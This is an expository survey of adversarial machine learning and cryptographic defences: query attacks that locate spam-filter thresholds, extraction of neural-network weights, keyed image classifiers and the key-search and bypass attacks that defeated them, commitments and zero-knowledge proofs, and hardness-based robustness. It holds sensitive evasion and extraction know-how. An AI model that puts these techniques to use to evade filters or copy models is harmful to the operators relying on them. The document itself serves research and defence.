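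In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) model users who see a list of possible classifiers, without probabilities, and make a change only if it satisfies all of them. For instance, a firm announces that its interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, but doesn't say which. Candidates who are weak in one of the two must prepare for both to be safe, and some will find that too much work.

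Giving users a list of possible classifiers, rather than the exact one, can make a simple classifier more accurate. In one simulation with two features, a linear classifier that took gaming into account was right 88.4% of the time when users knew it exactly, 94.5% with a list of two classifiers and 99.2% with a list of three. The actual classifier is still a straight line, but users change their features only if they can get past every line on the list, so the effective boundary has corners. The test data suited the method because the true boundary was also made from three lines. Hikri and Rosenfeld show that ambiguity can't raise the best attainable accuracy when the classifiers on the list differ only in their cutoff.

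This may burden qualified people, because adding a classifier to a given list can increase the effort they need to be sure of passing but never reduce it. In another simulation, however, the average effort for qualified users fell at first as the permitted list grew, because the defender could choose a better classifier, and then rose moderately. Some limit on the list is necessary, because an unrestricted defender could truthfully announce a classifier together with its exact opposite, which would tell people nothing.

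All this assumes that users want to be certain of passing. A job candidate with one interview may well want that, but a spammer with a million messages doesn't need certainty and can try a disguise for each classifier on the list to see which disguises get through.

### How a hidden classifier leaks

The sender can learn something about the rule from every decision. In the model of Lowd and Meek, an attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and he can submit any other message to see whether it is blocked. He looks for a message that gets through at no more than $k$ times the minimum cost of doing so, rather than trying to learn the whole filter. A type of filter counts as learnable if he can always find such a message with a number of queries polynomial in the size of the problem.

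Lowd and Meek prove that linear filters with continuous features are learnable for any $k$ above 1, if the attacker's cost is proportional to the size of each change. Changing feature $i$ lowers the score by $|w_i|/c_i$ for each unit of cost, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight and $c_i$ is its cost per unit of change. The attacker does best to change only the feature with the highest ratio, so he only has to find that feature. This doesn't work when each feature records only whether a word is present, because he can't add more of the best word. Lowd and Meek found efficient algorithms for that case too and tested them on spam data.

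An attacker needs few queries because each one can halve the uncertainty. If a threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 1, ten well-chosen test messages locate it to within 0.001. At ten queries per feature, an attacker needs about 10,000 queries for a filter with 1,000 features, which is a small number for someone who sends millions of spam messages.

For the mail operator, this means that secrecy helps only for a limited time. If she hides a threshold of 0.4, her error is 0.133 until spammers find the threshold and 0.333 afterwards. On average, this is better than the 0.267 error of the cautious threshold, 0.2, only if the secret lasts for more than a third of the time between threshold changes. She doesn't have to announce the 0.2 threshold, because its error is the same whether or not spammers know it.

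Recovering a neural network's parameters is harder, and an evader doesn't usually need to do it. But cryptanalysts have made a lot of progress on networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. In 2025 Kurian and Aysu published TraintoDefend, which trains groups of units to have similar weights so that an attacker can't easily separate them. They reported that existing attacks failed to extract their networks within 48 hours.

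Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) soon broke the defence in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* by changing the step of the attack that sorts measurements by unit. On six protected networks, the original attack recovered the weights of none of the first-layer units, while the modified attack recovered the weights of all of them, up to a scaling factor. The largest relative error was $2^{-22.27}$, or about two parts in ten million.

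This result is narrow in scope. The networks were small, fully connected and built to recognise handwritten digits, and those with two hidden layers had 8 to 64 units per layer. The attacker knew the architecture, could submit any input, and received the full numerical output with no limit on queries. A filter that only reports "blocked" or "delivered" reveals much less per query. According to Wu and colleagues, however, other attacks recover parameters from labels alone, and rounding the outputs doesn't reliably stop extraction either. I wouldn't conclude from this that someone can copy a large commercial classifier exactly, but it is a poor idea to rely on unpublished parameters staying secret.

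### Committing without publishing

Both models of partial disclosure assume the defender tells the truth. An examiner who announces "10 or 50" could still use 70, and a candidate who fails with 60 points would never find out why. A commitment scheme can prevent this without making the cutoff public.

To commit to a value $w$, the operator picks a random number $r$ and publishes $C=\mathrm{Commit}(w,r)$. To open the commitment later, she reveals $w$ and $r$, which anyone can check by recomputing $C$. The scheme is binding if she can't feasibly find a different value that opens the same $C$. It is hiding if $C$ gives nobody else any useful information about $w$. Without $r$, a spammer could find a two-decimal threshold between 0 and 1 by computing the commitment to each of the 101 possible values and seeing which one matches $C$.

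A standard construction, due to Torben Pedersen, is

$$C=g^{w}h^{r},$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work out exponents. It hides $w$ completely, since for every possible value there is some $r$ that would have given the same $C$. It is binding because opening $C$ in two ways would reveal the exponent that turns $g$ into $h$, which the operator isn't able to compute. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values:

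$$g^{w_1}h^{r_1}\cdot g^{w_2}h^{r_2}=g^{w_1+w_2}h^{r_1+r_2}.$$

The examiner could commit to her cutoff before the exam and open the commitment afterwards. This takes little computation and may be all she needs. A mail operator who wants to keep using her filter can't do the same, because opening the commitment would give spammers the weights. She can instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers define "nothing else" precisely by requiring that someone without the secret could simulate an exchange computationally indistinguishable from the real one.

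### Proving one decision

For example, the toy filter from the beginning blocked a message with "winner" (+2) and "prize" (+1) because the total exceeded 1. Suppose the sender complains that the operator blocked him out of spite.

1. Before any mail arrives, the operator doubles all the weights and the threshold to get whole numbers. "Winner" now counts 4, "prize" counts 2, and the filter blocks any score above 2. She publishes a commitment to the weight of every word in the dictionary, including the zeros, and makes the threshold public.
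2. The sender multiplies the commitments for the words in his message. The result is a commitment to their total, 6, although he can't read that number.
3. A blocked message must score at least 3. He divides his result by $g^3$, which gives a commitment to 6 − 3 = 3. The operator now has to prove that the number inside is not negative.
4. She writes the 3 as six binary digits, 000011, and commits to each digit separately, with random numbers chosen to add up correctly. For each digit she gives a short zero-knowledge proof that it is 0 or 1, without saying which.
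5. The sender combines the six commitments, giving each digit its proper place value, and checks that he gets the same commitment as in step 3.

The check works because arithmetic in the exponents wraps around at a huge number. A negative score would become an enormous positive one, too large to write in six binary digits, which can only represent numbers up to 63. The sender learns that the committed weights block his message, but not by how much or because of which word.

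A neural network needs a more general proof system. The operator translates the network's calculation into additions and multiplications of whole numbers and proves that each step follows from the earlier ones. Rounding the weights to whole numbers can change a few answers, so she has to commit to the rounded network and use it. Steps such as ReLU, where the network checks whether a number is positive, need something like the digit proof above.

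Modern proofs can be short and quick to check, but the operator usually needs far more computation to produce one than to make the decision itself, and the amount grows with the number of operations in the decision. The toy filter needs a few additions and one comparison, while a language model with billions of parameters performs billions of multiplications for every word or word fragment, and a complete proof has to account for all of them. Proofs are therefore much more practical for a small classifier that screens requests than for the large model behind it.

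An operator can save money by proving only some decisions. Suppose she gives every sender a signed record of the decision, and an auditor later picks records at random and demands proofs. If she departed from the committed filter in 1% of cases, checking 300 decisions would expose her with probability $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. This only works if she can't predict which decisions the auditor will choose.

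These tools guarantee consistency, but they don't by themselves make evasion harder. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "regards", the message still gets through the committed filter, and the operator can prove that she applied the filter correctly. He can also keep sending test messages, since a proof that hides the weights still reveals the filter's decision. Commitment may even help him a little, because an operator who retrains her filter has to publish a new commitment, so everyone can see that the filter has changed and it is time to start testing again.

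### Checking a random choice

Randomised classifiers are harder to audit because two identical messages can legitimately get different results. If an operator says she tosses a coin to choose between the spelling check and the padding check, a sender can't tell from one decision whether she tossed a fair coin, or any coin at all.

A verifiable random function solves most of this problem. The operator has a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which commits her to one output for every possible message. The outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. When she processes a message, she releases its output with a proof that the output is correct. An agreed rule then turns the output into a choice, for example the spelling check if the output is even and the padding check if it is odd. To stop her from trying keys until she finds one that favours her friends, both sides can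 add to each message a public random number drawn after she publishes her key.

With this method, identical messages get the same draw as long as the public number stays the same, which is what Lucas and colleagues wanted from reusing random numbers. But adding a single comma to a message gives it a new draw.

A simpler method is enough for the college that has time to verify only one of two credentials. The college commits to a random bit for each applicant, the applicant sends a bit of his own with the application, and the college then opens its commitment. If the bits match, the college verifies the first credential, and otherwise the second. If either side chooses its bit at random, the other cannot steer the result, provided that a college which refuses to open its commitment has to accept the applicant. Being able to check the draw can change what applicants do here, because the coin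 toss deterred faking only because they expected to be caught half the time. An applicant who suspects that the college always verifies the same credential may fake the other one.

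## Can a secret key protect a classifier?

Following Kerckhoffs's principle, an operator can publish a classifier's design, perhaps even its trained weights, and keep only a short key secret. The key must be easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries, the two requirements that Carlini and colleagues set for any secret. A good encryption key meets both, but image classifiers with keys have so far done worse on each.

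### Shuffling the picture

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy put a keyed shuffle in front of an ordinary neural network in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018). The key sets a single rearrangement of an image's 784 pixels, which the system applies to every image, both in training and before classification. Their attacker knows the network's architecture and training data and can see the label of any image he submits, but he doesn't know the key and can't observe any values inside the system.

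The shuffle doesn't remove adversarial examples. If no pixel has changed by more than $\epsilon$ before the shuffle, none has changed by more than $\epsilon$ after it, so the network behind the shuffle can be as fragile as any other. The defence relies instead on the attacker being unable to work out which pixels to change without the key.

On 1,000 handwritten digits, two standard attacks raised an unprotected network's error to between 92% and 100%, while the keyed network's error was between 9% and 18%. Without an attack, the shuffle raised the error from 1% to at most 3%. Taran and colleagues report no attack in which the attacker trains their own network with a guessed key, although their threat model allows it.

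The shuffle also reduces accuracy far more on photographs, because image networks rely on neighbouring pixels being similar. In *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, 2019), shuffling raised the error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 21% to 47%. Adding up the outputs of 25 networks, each with its own key, only reduced the error to 39%.

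A gentler transform worked better. It represents the image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and uses the key to select which waves in a chosen band to invert. With 15 networks, the error was 19% on unaltered images and 21% to 23% under attack.

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*, keep the shuffle but apply it only within small blocks. They cut each CIFAR-10 image into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and rearrange the 48 colour values in every block the same way. Their attacker knows everything, including the trained weights, except the key. The attacker guesses a key, shuffles the image with it, computes an attack on the shuffled image and undoes the shuffle.

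When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, accuracy fell only from 91.55% to 89.66%. For comparison, AprilPyone and Kiya list 46% for adversarial training. Such a large gap in favour of a simple shuffle is a good reason to ask whether the attacker was using the right method.

These keys are all harder to replace than an encryption key. The network is trained on images shuffled with one key, so changing the key means retraining the network.

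### Why counting keys is not enough

There are $n!$ ways to rearrange $n$ items. If the three colours of each pixel moved together, a block of 16 pixels would allow

$$16! = 20{,}922{,}789{,}888{,}000\approx 2.1\times 10^{13}$$

keys, or about 44 bits. A computer that tested a billion keys per second would get through them in under six hours, although a real test takes longer because it involves running the classifier. AprilPyone and Kiya move the colours separately, which gives 48! keys, or about 203 bits. Nobody will ever try them all.

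A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! possible keys, about 88 bits, but hobbyists break it with pencil and paper. A partly correct key gives partly readable text, so they can improve their guess a few letters at a time. Modern encryption prevents this because a key with even one wrong bit gives gibberish.

In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) tried to break three of their own transforms by searching for the key. The attacker starts with a random key, swaps two of its entries, and keeps the swap if the classifier's accuracy on a batch of 128 images improves. Ten passes over all pairs of entries take 11,280 trials.

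One of the transforms, Bit Flipping, inverts 24 of the 48 values in each block, turning dark into light. This allows about $3.2\times10^{13}$ keys. After the search, the attack fooled the classifier on 78% of images, compared with less than 4% for random guesses. Another transform, FFX Encryption, has the same number of possible patterns but passes the chosen values through an encrypted lookup table. After the search, the attack fooled the classifier on only 3% of images with FFX Encryption and 4% with the ordinary shuffle. The protection depends on whether an attacker can tell that a key is nearly correct.

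This attack requires the model's weights, as AprilPyone and Kiya point out, but their own threat model gives the attacker those weights. The attacker can then query a private copy of the classifier as often as he likes, and such queries revealed enough of the secret to defeat Bit Flipping.

### Different keys, same weaknesses

An evader doesn't need the key if the same inputs fool the classifier under most keys. Suppose the mail operator gives every word a secret code number and publishes her filter's weights by code number. A spammer can't look up the weight of "meeting", but he can train his own filter on similar mail, notice that "meeting" and "regards" lower its scores, and add those words to his message. They also lower the message's score in the operator's filter, because it learned from the same kind of mail. With 1,000 words there are 1000! possible codes, a number with 2,568 digits,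 but the attack works whichever one she picks.

Shuffling affects an image network more than renumbering affects a word filter, because it changes which patterns the network can easily learn. Networks with different keys may therefore make different mistakes. In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) tested how much these mistakes differ. They took a network already trained on about 14 million ordinary photographs and trained it further on shuffled ones. The attacker did the same with his own key, made altered images that fooled his copy, and tried them on the protected network.

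They used two kinds of further training. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 87 million of the network's parameters. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones, here 1.4 million. The table shows how often the protected network classified the attacked images correctly. Without an attack, it was correct about 80% to 83% of the time.

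| Block size | Key length in bits | Accuracy under attack, full fine-tuning | Accuracy under attack, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 203 | 81.45% | 51.56% |
| 8 × 8 | 1,184 | 80.68% | 7.62% |
| 16 × 16 | 6,259 | 79.58% | 0.73% |

With LoRA, the longest key gave the least protection. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that the few trainable parameters didn't fully capture the shuffle. The networks also shared nearly all their parameters, so it isn't surprising that they shared weaknesses. Attacks on the original network, which hadn't been trained on shuffled images, would not have revealed the problem alone, because they left the LoRA versions at 78% to 79% accuracy.

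### A separate key for every device

Even if an attacker can extract a key, the defender can limit the damage by giving each device a different key. Taran and colleagues suggest this for self-driving cars, and MaungMaung and colleagues for any device that runs its own classifier. The idea suits virus scanners because a malware author can buy a copy, take it apart and find a file that gets past it, but he makes money only if the file also gets past other people's copies.

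Separate keys help in this case only if attacks don't carry over from one key to another. The experiment with guessed keys tests this, since the attacker's network is in effect another device's network. Fully fine-tuned networks resisted the attacks in the test, but those fine-tuned with LoRA did not. Full fine-tuning took about 15 hours per network on four high-end graphics processors, or 60 processor-hours, compared with 20 for LoRA. At that rate, fully fine-tuning networks for 10,000 devices would take 600,000 processor-hours.

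A separate key for each device also does little when the device's owner is the evader. He can study his own copy for as long as he likes, and he doesn't need the results to work on other devices. The same is true of a mail service that runs one filter for all its customers, because a spammer who beats that filter has beaten it for everyone.

### Going around the key

Taran and colleagues argued that an attacker couldn't train a "bypass", a substitute for the secret shuffle, because he never sees the shuffle's output. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) found a way to train one without seeing that output, provided the attacker has the classifier's weights.

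Write $f$ for the network behind the secret transform. The attacker freezes $f$, puts a trainable function $h_\psi$ in front of it, and adjusts the parameters $\psi$ until the combination labels ordinary training images correctly:

$$\psi^*=\arg\min_{\psi}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[L\big(f(h_\psi(x)),\,y\big)\big].$$

The attacker then has a complete classifier with no secret in it. He can compute its gradient, build adversarial examples against it and submit them to the real system. The function $h_\psi$ only has to produce inputs that $f$ classifies correctly, even if they don't match the secret shuffle, and the weights of $f$ already contain a lot of information about what such inputs look like.

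Rusu and colleagues report that this attack invalidated a key-based defence that researchers had assumed was robust. They warn that cryptographic principles don't by themselves prevent efficient attacks, citing block-wise shuffling. Shuffling's designers had tried attacks including random guesses, the swapping search and networks trained under other keys, but none had fooled it on much more than 5% of images.

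A defender can block the bypass by hiding the weights as well, as Taran and colleagues do. But then the secret is the whole network, which is much larger than a key, and attackers may be able to extract it by querying it.

Rusu and colleagues also built a keyed defence called LINAC. It trains a tiny network on each image to output the colour at any given position, then passes the activations of that network's middle layer to the classifier instead of the pixels. A 64-bit key determines the tiny network's starting parameters and the order in which it learns the pixels, so an attacker without the key can't compute what the classifier receives.

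LINAC resisted many of the attacks tried against it, although the bypass found more adversarial examples than the other attacks did. Its key is less than a third as long as that of block-wise shuffling, so key length can't explain why LINAC held up better. The LINAC paper doesn't claim that the classifier is robust, which seems right, because nobody has shown that breaking it requires solving a hard problem. Replacing the key still means retraining the classifier.

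### A detector with secret bits

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, October 2026) describes a keyed defence that flags altered images instead of trying to label them correctly. The defence turns each pixel value into a whole number and rounds it to the nearest prime above or below, depending on a secret bit. For example, 0.38 becomes 38, which is rounded to 37 or 41, giving 0.37 or 0.41.

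The detector then finds the known images closest to the new one, once by the rounded pixels and once by the features a neural network computes. A successful attack moves an image towards the wrong class in the network's features but hardly moves it in the rounded pixels. A small classifier uses six measures of this mismatch to decide whether to flag the image.

The detector's accuracy was above 95% on 12 of 13 attacks and 86% on the other, Gaussian blur. Kaul and colleagues then tested attackers who know the architecture but not the secret bits, and who try to reduce the mismatch while fooling the network. Accuracy dropped to between 84% and 90%. If errors are equally common on altered and unaltered images, the detector misses 10% to 16% of attacks and wrongly flags the same share of unaltered images. A service that handles a million images a day, nearly all of them unaltered, would then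 get at least about 100,000 false alarms.

The detector's secret is fairly easy to replace. The main network doesn't depend on the secret bits, so the operator can draw new ones, round the reference images again and refit the small classifier.

The bits may not hide much. Kaul and colleagues discuss pixel values with four decimals. The largest gap between neighbouring primes below 10,000 is 36, so any two keys round the same value to results at most 0.0036 apart. That is less than one brightness step in an ordinary digital image (1/255, or 0.0039). An attacker who makes up his own bits therefore gets almost the same picture as the defender.

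The word "provable" in the title refers to theorems about the mismatch, not about the secrecy of the bits. The theorems show that the detector rarely errs if the mismatch for altered images differs from that for clean ones by a positive margin. The formula for the margin can also give zero, in which case there is no guarantee, and the adaptive attackers were trying to shrink this difference. They partly succeeded, so the 84% is an upper limit on how well the detector does against a determined opponent. A better attack could lower it, and more tests of this kind cannot make it a guarantee.

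### A key that comes with a proof

A secret key provably works for the simpler task of checking whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter is a compact way to store the set for this check. Suppose the mail operator lets a million trusted senders skip her spam filter. She starts with a row of about ten million zeros. For each trusted address, she uses several hash functions (fixed rules that scramble an input into a number) to choose positions in the row, and sets those positions to 1. To check a sender, she computes the positions for that address and accepts it if they all contain a 1.

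The Bloom filter never rejects a trusted address, but it wrongly accepts about 1% of other addresses. If the hash functions are public, a spammer who knows many of the trusted addresses can work out which of the filter's positions contain a 1. He can then search on his own computer for an untrusted address that the filter will accept.

In 2015 Moni Naor and Eylon Yogev studied attacks on a filter that tests whether an item belongs to a set. The attacker may choose the set and then query the filter, using each answer to pick the next item. At the end he must name an item outside the set that he hasn't yet queried. The filter is secure if the probability that it accepts this item exceeds its ordinary error rate by at most a negligible amount. Naor and Yogev pass every item through a keyed pseudorandom function before storing it or looking it up. Nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish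 the function's outputs from random ones.

1. Imagine that the operator replaces the keyed function with a truly random one. A computationally bounded attacker can't notice the difference, because otherwise he could be used as a test that distinguishes the keyed function from a random one.
2. With a truly random function, every new item lands in a fresh random place, whatever the attacker has learned from earlier answers.
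3. His final choice is therefore no better than an item picked at random, which the filter accepts at its ordinary error rate.

Such keyed functions exist if one-way functions do, that is, functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, although nobody has proved it. Naor and Yogev also prove the converse, that without one-way functions, a bounded attacker can beat any such filter that saves a substantial amount of memory.

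This key passes both of Carlini and colleagues' tests. To replace it, the operator rebuilds the row from her list, which takes seconds for a million addresses. An attacker can't learn anything useful about the key from the filter's answers, because he can't tell them from the answers of a filter without a key. But the guarantee doesn't cover addresses he has already tried. A spammer who tries about 100 addresses will probably find one that the filter accepts by accident, and he can keep using it until the operator changes the key.

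### Why the proof stops at classifiers

The proof works because the keyed function destroys every relation between items, so two addresses that differ by one letter map to unrelated outputs. This does not impair the Bloom filter, which only has to recognise exact copies of what it has stored.

A classifier can label inputs it has never seen only because they resemble the examples it learned from. If an operator passed whole photographs through a pseudorandom function, two pictures of the same cat that differed in one pixel would look unrelated. The network could memorise its training images but would do no better than guessing on new ones. AprilPyone and Kiya saw a milder form of this effect, with accuracy on unaltered images falling from 94% to 74% as their blocks grew from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 pixels.

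Designers of keyed classifiers therefore choose transforms that keep some of the resemblance, which attackers can then exploit. A keyed Bloom filter's false positives are scattered at random, so finding one doesn't help an attacker find another, whereas a classifier's mistakes follow patterns that an attacker with similar data can learn. A secure keyed classifier may still be possible, but it would need a different proof from the Bloom filter's.

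Learned Bloom filters, which Tim Kraska and colleagues proposed in 2018, combine the two. A small classifier learns to recognise members of the set, and an ordinary Bloom filter stores the members it misses, so the system still never rejects a member. This saves memory if the members have something in common, for instance if most trusted senders write from universities. But Michael Mitzenmacher pointed out that the error rate depends on which items people ask about. A spammer who discovers that the classifier accepts university addresses can make up as many as he wants, and adding a secret key to the Bloom filter doesn't help, because these addresses never reach it.

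The operator can close this gap by checking the classifier's acceptances against a second keyed Bloom filter, which stores the members that the classifier recognises. Every acceptance then has to pass a keyed filter, so the proof applies again. However, if both filters have an error rate of 1%, together they use as much memory as one filter for the whole set would without the classifier.

To save memory, she has to make the filter behind the classifier less strict. Suppose the classifier recognises 80% of members and wrongly accepts 10% of ordinary non-members. If the filter behind it has an error rate of 10% and the other filter has one of 1%, the system wrongly accepts 1.9% of ordinary non-members. It needs 5.8 bits per member plus the memory for the classifier, whereas a single keyed filter with the same error rate needs 8.2 bits per member. But a spammer who has learned which addresses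 the classifier accepts has a 10% chance of getting each new address accepted, about five times his chance with the single filter.

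## Can computational hardness make a classifier robust?

The keyed Bloom filter is secure only against attackers with limited computing power. A classifier would have similar protection if evasions existed but took too long to find. Hardness can also work against the defender, because finding a robust classifier may take too long even when one exists.

### Evasions that take too long to find

Most proofs of robustness show that no adversarial example exists within some distance of an input. Encryption with a short key could never meet a standard like that, because the right key always exists and an attacker with unlimited time could find it. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether a classifier could likewise be safe because attackers don't have enough time to find adversarial examples, and they constructed a task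 for which such a classifier exists.

Safety is defined through a game between a referee and an attacker. The referee trains a classifier, draws a fresh labelled example and gives it to the attacker, who can query the classifier and draw more examples. The attacker wins if he changes at most a given number of bits and the classifier mislabels the result without flagging it. He also wins, without changing anything, if the classifier mislabels or flags the original example.

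The construction uses digital signatures. A signer generates a private signing key and a matching public verification key. She uses the signing key to compute a short string, the signature, from a message. Anyone with the verification key can check that the signature belongs to that message. The scheme is secure if a computationally bounded attacker who has seen a valid signature on one message has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on another. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

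Garg and colleagues start with any classifier $h$, however fragile, and turn its task into a new one.

1. Draw an ordinary input $x$, such as a picture, together with its label.
2. Generate a new pair of keys for this input alone and sign $x$.
3. Encode the verification key with an error-correcting code. The code adds enough redundancy for a decoder to recover the key even after someone has altered a fixed share of the encoded bits.
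4. Attach the signature and the encoded key to $x$, and keep the label. The signing key stays out of the data.
5. To classify an input, decode the verification key and check the signature. If it is valid, output the label that $h$ gives to $x$. If not, flag the input.

An attacker who alters the picture must forge a new signature for it. If he replaces only the signature, the label doesn't change. He could also generate his own pair of keys, sign any picture he likes and substitute his own verification key, but the error-correcting code means that replacing the key takes many changes to the input.

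Suppose the encoded key is 10,000 bits long, the code can correct errors in 10% of them, a signature takes 256 bits, and changing 20 bits of the picture fools $h$. A computationally bounded attacker has to change more than 1,000 bits, because otherwise the decoder restores the original key. An attacker with unlimited time can try the $2^{256}$ possible signatures until one is valid, so he has to change at most 276 bits, 20 in the picture and up to 256 in the signature.

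In general, let $n$ be the length of the encoded key, $e$ the share of errors that the code corrects, and $b$ the number of changes that fool $h$. Garg and colleagues prove that polynomial-time attackers who change up to $en$ bits can't raise the error noticeably above the ordinary error of $h$. Unlimited attackers do as much damage as they would to $h$ itself with only

$$b+\mathrm{polylog}(n)$$

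changes, where the second term is the length of the signature and grows like a power of $\log n$. Tolerance of efficient attacks therefore grows in proportion to $n$, while tolerance of unlimited attacks hardly grows at all. Signatures this short require a stronger assumption than usual, namely one-way functions that take exponential time to invert.

The signature provides all of this protection, and the classifier $h$ is as fragile as before. Once $n$ is large, an attacker could replace the whole picture without exceeding his limit, and the system would still flag it. It would also flag a picture that somebody had harmlessly resaved in another format because, like the Bloom filter, it recognises only exact copies.

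An honest party also has to sign each input before the attacker gets it. A camera could sign its own photographs, but a spammer writes his own messages, so he can pad a message and then sign it with keys he has just generated. The limit on changes doesn't restrain him, because his message has no honest original.

Flagging isn't always an option. A car, for instance, has to decide at once what a traffic sign means. For such cases, Garg and colleagues give a second construction, in which the classifier always outputs one of two labels. Each input carries many copies of a signature, which is valid if the label is 1 and invalid if it is 0. The classifier outputs 1 if any copy is valid. An efficient attacker can't forge a valid signature and isn't allowed to change enough of the input to spoil every valid copy, so the error stays close to zero. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge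 one copy and turn every 0 into a 1, which raises the error to one half. This task is even more artificial, since the label depends only on whether the signature is valid.

Some hardness assumption is unavoidable. Garg and colleagues also show that if a classifier is noticeably safer against efficient attackers than against attackers with unlimited computation, then one can generate logical puzzles that nearly always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve. This result requires that one can efficiently generate examples and measure the distance between inputs. Solving a puzzle means finding an altered input, close enough to the original, that the classifier gets wrong. If efficient algorithms could always solve these puzzles, efficient attackers would do as well as unlimited ones.

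### Where efficient attackers need few changes

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, two of the same authors, had earlier found a large class of tasks in which limiting the attacker's computing power doesn't protect the classifier (*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, 2018). They assume that the $n$ coordinates of an input are independent and that the attacker can change only a limited number of them. If the classifier starts with a fixed error rate, say 1%, an efficient attacker can make it fail almost always by changing on the order of $\sqrt n$ coordinates.

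The reason is concentration of measure. Suppose a classifier's input is a sequence of 10,000 fair coin tosses, and it errs exactly when more than 5,116 are heads, which happens about 1% of the time. A typical sequence has about 5,000 heads, so turning over 117 tails, or 1.2% of the coins, is enough to cause an error. With a million coins and the same error rate, turning over about 0.12% is enough. For an error region of any shape that has a fixed share of the probability, nearly every sequence of $n$ tosses lies within about $\sqrt n$ changes of it.

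This proves that evasions exist but doesn't help an attacker find them. The search is easy when the error region depends only on the number of heads, but when the region is irregular, he has to decide which of 10,000 coins to turn, and there are too many combinations to try. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody give him an efficient method. For each coordinate in turn, he fills in the remaining ones at random to estimate how each possible value affects the chance of ending in an error. If some value would raise this chance by more than a small threshold, he chooses it. If the existing value would lower the chance by more than the threshold, he replaces it. Otherwise he leaves the coordinate alone. With a threshold of order $1/\sqrt n$, he makes on the order of $\sqrt n$ changes, because each gains or avoids losing at least about that much probability, and the total can't exceed 1.

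To raise the error from $\mu$ to $\rho$, the number of changes he needs on average is at most

$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}.$$

This bound is weak for small inputs. With 10,000 coordinates, raising the error from 1% to 99% could take up to 46,000 changes, which is more than the number of coordinates. With 100 million coordinates, the limit is 4.6 million changes, or 4.6% of the coordinates. The bound is also useless if the initial error is below about $1/\sqrt n$, whereas attackers with unlimited time can start from far smaller errors. Very accurate classifiers might therefore still benefit from limits on the attacker's computing time, a question Mahloujifar and Mahmoody leave open.

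Their theorem assumes that the coordinates of an input are independent. It doesn't contradict the signature construction, because the bits of a signature depend on the message. Photographs don't satisfy the assumption either, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, but they also lack the signatures that the construction needs. Garg and colleagues list image classification among the problems for which nobody knows whether hardness can help.

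### Robust classifiers that take too long to learn

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible explanations for why every known image classifier had turned out to be vulnerable. There may be no robust classifier, or finding one may need too much data. There may be enough data but no feasible way to compute the classifier from it. Or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

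Robust classifiers may be hard to learn because of the computation required, rather than a shortage of data. Suppose that one of $N$ candidate classifiers is robust. A learner can compute each candidate's worst-case error on the training examples and pick the candidate with the lowest, and the number of examples she needs grows only with $\log N$. With $2^{1000}$ candidates, she needs about 1,000 times as many examples as with two, but she also has to test all $2^{1000}$ candidates, which is computationally infeasible.

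Bubeck and colleagues construct a task to show that computation can be the real obstacle. Both classes look like the same cloud of random points, except along a few hidden directions where they are far apart. A robust classifier uses these hidden directions. A learner can find a simple linear classifier that works well on unaltered inputs, but small changes to those inputs defeat it.

Their proof covers learners that use statistical queries, which ask for averages over the data and never look at individual examples. For example, a learner might ask what share of spam contains the word "winner". Most standard methods, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks, work this way or can be made to. In this task the averages reveal almost nothing unless the learner happens to ask about the right directions, so learning takes exponentially many queries. The proof doesn't cover methods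 such as nearest-neighbour classification, which compares a new input with individual examples, but Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for every efficient learner.

Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee et al., 2018) extended the result to all polynomial-time learners by adding a cryptographic assumption. One class consists of random strings and the other of strings from a generator based on the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can recognise the generator's output, but without them this would require deciding which numbers are squares modulo the product, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Under this assumption, a robust classifier with the primes built in exists, but no efficient learner can find it from examples.

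*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) points out that, in this result, the classifier with the primes is efficient only against a handful of altered bits. To undo an attack, it has to try every combination of bits that could have been altered, and there are already 166 million ways to alter three bits out of 1,000.

Degwekar and colleagues remove the weakness with the two tools that have already appeared, a keyed pseudorandom function and an error-correcting code. Let $F_k(x)$ be a single pseudorandom bit that depends on $x$ and a secret key $k$. Examples of the two classes look like this:

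$$\text{class 0: }\big(0,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,\,F_k(x))\big),\qquad \text{class 1: }\big(1,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,\,1-F_k(x))\big).$$

The first bit reveals the class, so a learner who uses it makes no mistakes on unaltered examples. An attacker can defeat this learner by setting that bit to 0 every time. A classifier with $k$ built in ignores the first bit, decodes the rest to get $x$ and another bit, and checks whether that bit equals $F_k(x)$. This works even if an attacker has altered up to an eighth of all the bits. Without the first bit, a learner who has seen only examples would have to predict $F_k$ on an $x$ she has never seen, and the function's security means that she can't do noticeably better than guessing.

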